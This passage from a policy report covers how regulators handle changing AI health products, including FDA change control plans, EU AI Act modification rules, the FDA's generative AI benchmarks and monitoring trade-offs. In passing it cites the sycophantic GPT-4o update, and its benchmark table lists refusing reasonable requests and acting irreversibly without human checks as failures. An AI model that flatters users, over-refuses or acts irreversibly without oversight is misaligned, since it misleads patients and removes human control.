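| Pre-release tests | Partial: replay and extrapolation help with known behaviour, but forecasts can miss badly | Poor: testers may have only three weeks and no users to follow | Poor: the tests involve no wider population | Poor for benchmarks, better for replay of real chats | Partial: automated searches of replayed conversations can find new problems |
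| Outcome registry | Good if it covers nearly all users | Good: it can follow people for years | Partial: it can compare regions if it includes non-users | Good: it records results of real use | Poor: it collects a fixed list of outcomes |
| Incident reports | Partial: they reveal single cases but not rates | Poor: people seldom connect a late harm with an old conversation | Partial: bystanders can report if they know AI was involved | Good: they come from real use | Good for harms people notice, but users who enjoy flattery don't complain |

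## What regulators require when a model changes

Every method in the table above misses some kinds of harm, so a regulator never has complete evidence about an AI product. The regulator has to decide how much uncertainty to accept when the product first goes on sale, and later which changes need new evidence. Medical device rules cover both decisions in the most detail, although regulators wrote most of those rules for software that produces a score or a label.

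### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA authorisation before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a sepsis model that needs retraining every few months, that would mean an almost continuous series of applications. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids this. The maker submits the plan with its original application, and once the FDA has authorised it, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

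- a description of the changes the maker expects to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the pass marks
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks

A version that fails its tests can't go on sale under the plan, and a change that the plan doesn't describe may need a new application.

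The first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One was for Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides a nurse in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In its main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the size of the left ventricle from 98.8% of the scans. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes, with the measures and pass marks for testing them. A retrained version still does the same job, so the maker can test it much like the original, by checking whether the pictures are good enough.

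A plan works less well when another company replaces the language model behind a product:

| Part of the plan | Retraining a sepsis model | Replacing an assistant's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Same inputs and same output; new weights from recent patients | Whatever the vendor releases next |
| Test protocol | Missed cases and false alarms, counted on stored records | Open-ended replies, which may contain new kinds of error |
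| Impact assessment | Known risks, such as worse predictions for older patients | Risks of a model that doesn't exist yet |

The maker could write a plan allowing any successor that passes a fixed set of tests, but those tests would cover only the failures the maker had thought of. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan built on its tests would probably have allowed the GPT-4o update. Digital Health Insights also raises the question of what happens if nobody can fully specify future modifications in advance.

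The maker also doesn't control when the vendor retires the old model. If that happens before any successor passes, the maker has to withdraw its product or urgently ask the FDA for a new authorisation. A PCCP is still useful for the parts of a version the maker controls, such as the prompt, the retrieval documents and the date it moves from one pinned snapshot to another.

### "Substantial modification" in Europe

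Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system goes on learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

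This resembles a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), except that providers of many stand-alone systems do the assessment themselves, so no regulator would have approved the planned changes. Suppose a company sells schools a tool that marks exams, and its technical file says the tool will move to each new foundation model that passes certain tests. The company could argue that it had planned every later replacement. Whether that argument succeeds will depend largely on how much detail authorities expect in such a plan.

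Under Article 25, deployers also take on a provider's duties if they substantially modify a high-risk system, or if they give a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a university would take on these duties if it wrote a system prompt to make an ordinary chatbot rank applicants.

After a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for some purposes, such as the blood-pressure trial. Its outcome is measured six months after a patient starts, so a deployer could delete the logs of the first conversations just as the result came in.

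The EU has postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption protects existing customers from sudden withdrawals, but it gives providers a reason to delay improvements or to describe them as minor.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has stayed closer to the American approach. In 2023 it published joint principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada, under which a plan should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and suited to the product's whole life. Since June 16, 2025, companies that sell devices in Great Britain have had to follow more detailed rules on postmarket surveillance. The MHRA studies harder cases in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators try out ways of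 testing a product before the rules are settled. One early participant, Newton's Tree, brought a service that monitors AI tools across several hospitals. The programme can show whether a monitoring method is practical, but taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

The FDA's most direct treatment of language models is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on August 18, 2026. The paper is not draft or final guidance. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for future applications, and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

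The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently a function acts, from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists some of the FDA paper's examples of risk levels. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, although both are only advice. Among functions that act on their own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

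A disclaimer doesn't move a function down the grid. An assistant that tells a patient to double a dose is still directing an action, even if it adds "talk to your doctor". The FDA also wants to judge whole conversations, because a chat may begin with general information and end with instructions. Sending everyone to hospital also counts as a failure.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but argues that manufacturers and reviewers would have no consistent way to place a device on them. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if a small change in a device's position on the grid greatly increases the requirements, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. These objections seem reasonable, particularly for chatbots, because an update could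 make one more directive without changing its stated purpose.

### Ten tests and five kinds of clinical check

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, which borrows from the way doctors qualify. Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet. She passes exams, practises under supervision, and stays subject to checks afterwards. For a device, the equivalent of the exam is a set of benchmarks covering up to ten elements, depending on its purpose and risk:

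| Group | Element | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Reassuring a patient who needs urgent care |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Giving way to manipulation, or refusing reasonable requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Sounding sure when the evidence is disputed |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Missing a drug interaction |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis without enough questions |
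| Clinical skill | Calculation | Getting a dose wrong for a patient's weight |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Using language that patients can't follow |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Changing the answer when someone rewords the question |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Giving worse answers to people with certain accents |
| Agents | Multi-step tasks | Overlooking a tool's error, or acting irreversibly without a human check |

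The maker would test the finished product, including its prompts and filters, rather than the foundation model alone. The graders, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The element on gathering information is welcome because people in the Oxford study of health advice often failed to give chatbots the right details.

The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to tests of general "competency", a word it thinks suggests human-like ability. Testing specific tasks also makes practical sense, because a good overall score is weaker evidence of how a model will do on untested tasks than it would be for a doctor. A doctor who passes her exams can usually be trusted with a slightly different case, but GPT-4 improved on some tasks and got much worse at another between two snapshots.

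Benchmarks can also mislead in the ways already described, and the FDA's paper acknowledges several of them, including contamination and saturation. It therefore adds "clinical confirmation", for which it suggests five methods, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation, in which the maker runs the device on information from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but clinicians don't see its outputs.
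3. Standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play the patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which qualified clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. A prospective study, which follows patients as they use the device and is sometimes an RCT.

Some devices wouldn't need a prospective study, but for the blood-pressure assistant, only that last method could show whether more patients get their blood pressure under control. The first four methods can show that its advice is sound. That would be enough if doctors already knew that patients who get such advice will follow it and benefit, but they don't know that about a new kind of assistant.

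When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. If the standard is a median clinician, a new version could be noticeably worse than the last and still pass, so a regulator would also need to compare it with the version it replaces.

### When the vendor changes the model

The FDA's paper covers changes by the device's maker, models that keep changing in use, and updates by the foundation model's developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the possible requirements. These range from only documenting the change in the maker's own quality system to getting the FDA's authorisation before putting it into use, with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in between. In each case, the maker could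 rerun the original benchmarks and compare the results with the scores from the first authorisation.

The maker first has to know that something has changed. Contracts can require the vendor to give notice, and pinning a model snapshot helps, although filters around the model may still change. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change by a cloud vendor. This is a sensible safeguard, but the threshold has to be chosen carefully. If each nightly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the maker can expect about 18 a year. At 0.1%, it can expect one every two or three years, but small declines would take longer to notice.

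To help device makers who don't know much about the model they rent, the FDA has also suggested a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send confidential information to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to it in an application, with the developer's permission, without seeing it. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to drug regulation, where a supplier of gel capsules can tell the FDA how it makes them without telling the drug company. The file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates.

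A file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes. The comparison with capsules is also limited, because a supplier can keep making the same capsule for years, while a file on GPT-5 would have been several releases out of date within 15 months. The commitment to announce updates may therefore be more useful than the technical description. But the FDA's paper notes that developers have little incentive to disclose, and a developer that sells mostly to businesses outside medicine may not bother.

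### Less certainty at the start, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The paper suggests three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for gradual changes in performance (drift).

 

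In 2024 Innolitics, which sells help with premarket applications, proposed that the FDA accept a lighter submission from device makers in exchange for nightly testing. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. It also argues that monitoring continues through every update and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, but its point about updates is right.

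Delay also has a cost for patients, which a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 patients a month would start using the blood-pressure assistant, and a premarket trial would hold it back for 17 months. If the assistant works, 4 more patients in every 100 get their blood pressure under control, so the delay costs 17,000 × 0.04 = 680 patients that benefit. If it does harm instead, and 4 fewer in every 100 reach their target, early release hurts 40 patients a month until somebody notices. The last column shows how likely the assistant has to be to work for early release to come out ahead:

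| Time until monitoring reveals the harm | Patients worse off | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 360 | 35% |
| 5 years | 2,400 | 78% |

The calculation assumes that the trial would have given the right answer and that the two effects are equally large. A harm such as a fatal overdose would greatly raise the required probability. But the calculation still shows that the case for the trade depends on how quickly monitoring detects a failure.

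All three forms of monitoring in the FDA's paper track the device's inputs and outputs, not patients' blood pressure. If the FDA authorised the assistant without knowing whether patients benefit, it would still not know five years later, even if the benchmarks were repeated every month. Authorising a device first and monitoring it later makes sense for doubts that monitoring can settle, such as how often the assistant gives a wrong dose. To find out whether patients benefit, the maker would have to compare their outcomes with those of similar people without the assistant, which is easiest before launch. After launch, patients may not want to give up the assistant, just as METR found that developers who relied on AI no longer wanted to work without it.

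Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that earlier FDA guidance already allowed postmarket data to fill gaps in the evidence, but that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to allow this in practice. She thinks the proposed postmarket controls may require new legal powers. Quality rules also require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, which is poorly suited to a product whose performance can drift without any distinct change.

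According to Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices lets the FDA require a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on the market. But once a product is earning money, its maker has less reason to look hard for problems. DePuy, for example, left its hip implant on the market for years after registries had identified it as an outlier. A condition that ends the authorisation automatically if the data are late or bad would be stronger than a promise to monitor.

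The agency also has little experience with such products. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may be why the two counts differ.

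### What doctors, patients and companies want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The groups that commented disagree more about who should monitor these devices than about whether anyone should.

The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Other healthcare provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for their tools' safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

 

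John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, had earlier written that physicians must be able to trust that somebody has rigorously evaluated such systems before they enter patient care, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. That position is in tension with accepting more uncertainty at the start.

Developers know their models best, but hospitals have information that developers can't see, such as which patients came back with complications. If the law made developers solely responsible, hospitals would have less reason to share it.

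The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and it opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it. It believes the risk depends on whether a qualified person checks the output before anyone acts on it. It also wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment alone would be enough evidence.

When the FDA asked for comments in 2025 on monitoring AI devices in use, patients called for stronger postmarket reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even when their makers don't market them for health.

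RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists AdvaMed, the largest trade association for device makers, among the groups that urged the FDA to use its existing quality rules. AdvaMed also wants the agency to make full use of PCCPs so that patients get improvements sooner, 24x7 reported. Together, these positions would let manufacturers update devices faster without new monitoring duties, whereas the FDA describes faster updates in exchange for monitoring. Among individual companies, UpDoc's chief executive praised the FDA's paper and warned that without federal leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules, while the head of Aidoc, which makes imaging software, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

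### Permission in stages

Two American pilots let AI products reach patients before anyone has the usual evidence. The FDA's pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting the authorisation they would normally need. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 and linked it to a Medicare payment scheme for chronic conditions, including high blood pressure.

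TEMPO could fill the gap left by benchmarks because it concerns patient outcomes. But results without a comparison group are easy to misread. People tend to join a blood-pressure programme when their readings are unusually high, and many would have lower readings a few months later anyway. If 30% of participants reach their target, nobody can tell how many did so because of the AI. Companies could solve this by randomly assigning some applicants to start three months later.

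Utah's pilot reduces physician supervision as the number of patients grows. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

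By the rule of three, a clean record at each stage would rule out the following:

| Patients without a harmful prescription | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 100 were harmful | Chance if 1 in 1,000 were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |

The first stage would therefore miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 100 more than a third of the time. The second would almost certainly catch it, but would probably miss a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that the physician recognises every bad prescription. If she misses half of them, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

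This may be enough for mild creams. The risk is concentrated in small groups, since some acne treatments, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable during pregnancy. If the list included such a treatment and 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 patients would include only ten who were pregnant. Ten cases without an error would rule out only error rates above 26%. It would be better to test this directly, with simulated patients who mention a pregnancy late in the conversation or only when asked.

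The weekly sample has to catch whatever changes after the 500th patient. Suppose an update makes 1 prescription in 200 harmful, the system issues 200 a week, and a physician checks 20 of them. The physician would need 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful prescription, and by then the system would have issued about 30 of them. Restarting the count whenever the underlying model changes would bring back full supervision when it is most needed. At 200 patients a week, a new version would complete both stages in two and a half weeks, so the delay would be short.

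The same approach would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill. To rule out a fatal error rate above 1 in 10,000 patients, a physician would have to approve about 30,000 prescriptions in a row without finding a fatal error.

### Rules that apply to each release of a general model

Many people ask ordinary chatbots for health advice, and the FDA's device rules don't currently cover those chatbots. Laws on general-purpose models do, but most of these laws address documentation or catastrophic risks rather than the quality of the advice.

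In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation up to date since August 2025, and to give companies that build on a model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. This resembles the FDA's master file, except that it is compulsory and the information goes directly to the companies. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report when they release such a model. The code allows lighter testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. This is a form of bridging evidence and has the same weakness, which is that the developer has to show that the new model is similar in the ways that matter.

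California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outsiders took part in them. Developers don't have to wait for the state's approval before deploying.

Congress is considering stricter rules. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

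| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for some unintended actions by models; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

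The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the FDA authorises a device. Its effect would depend heavily on how long approval took. METR's 16-week review of Anthropic's research risks was longer than the gap between OpenAI's recent main releases. Approval at METR's pace would force developers to release less often or to submit a new model before they had an answer on the last one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and OpenAI released seven successors to GPT-5 in less time.

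None of the six changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 altered the model itself, so a law that applied only to new models would have missed them. A law that required approval for every change would have delayed both the faults and the fixes. A regulator could instead require approval for new weights and a dated public notice for changes to the prompts, tools and filters around them. It could also allow developers to reverse a harmful change immediately and report it afterwards.
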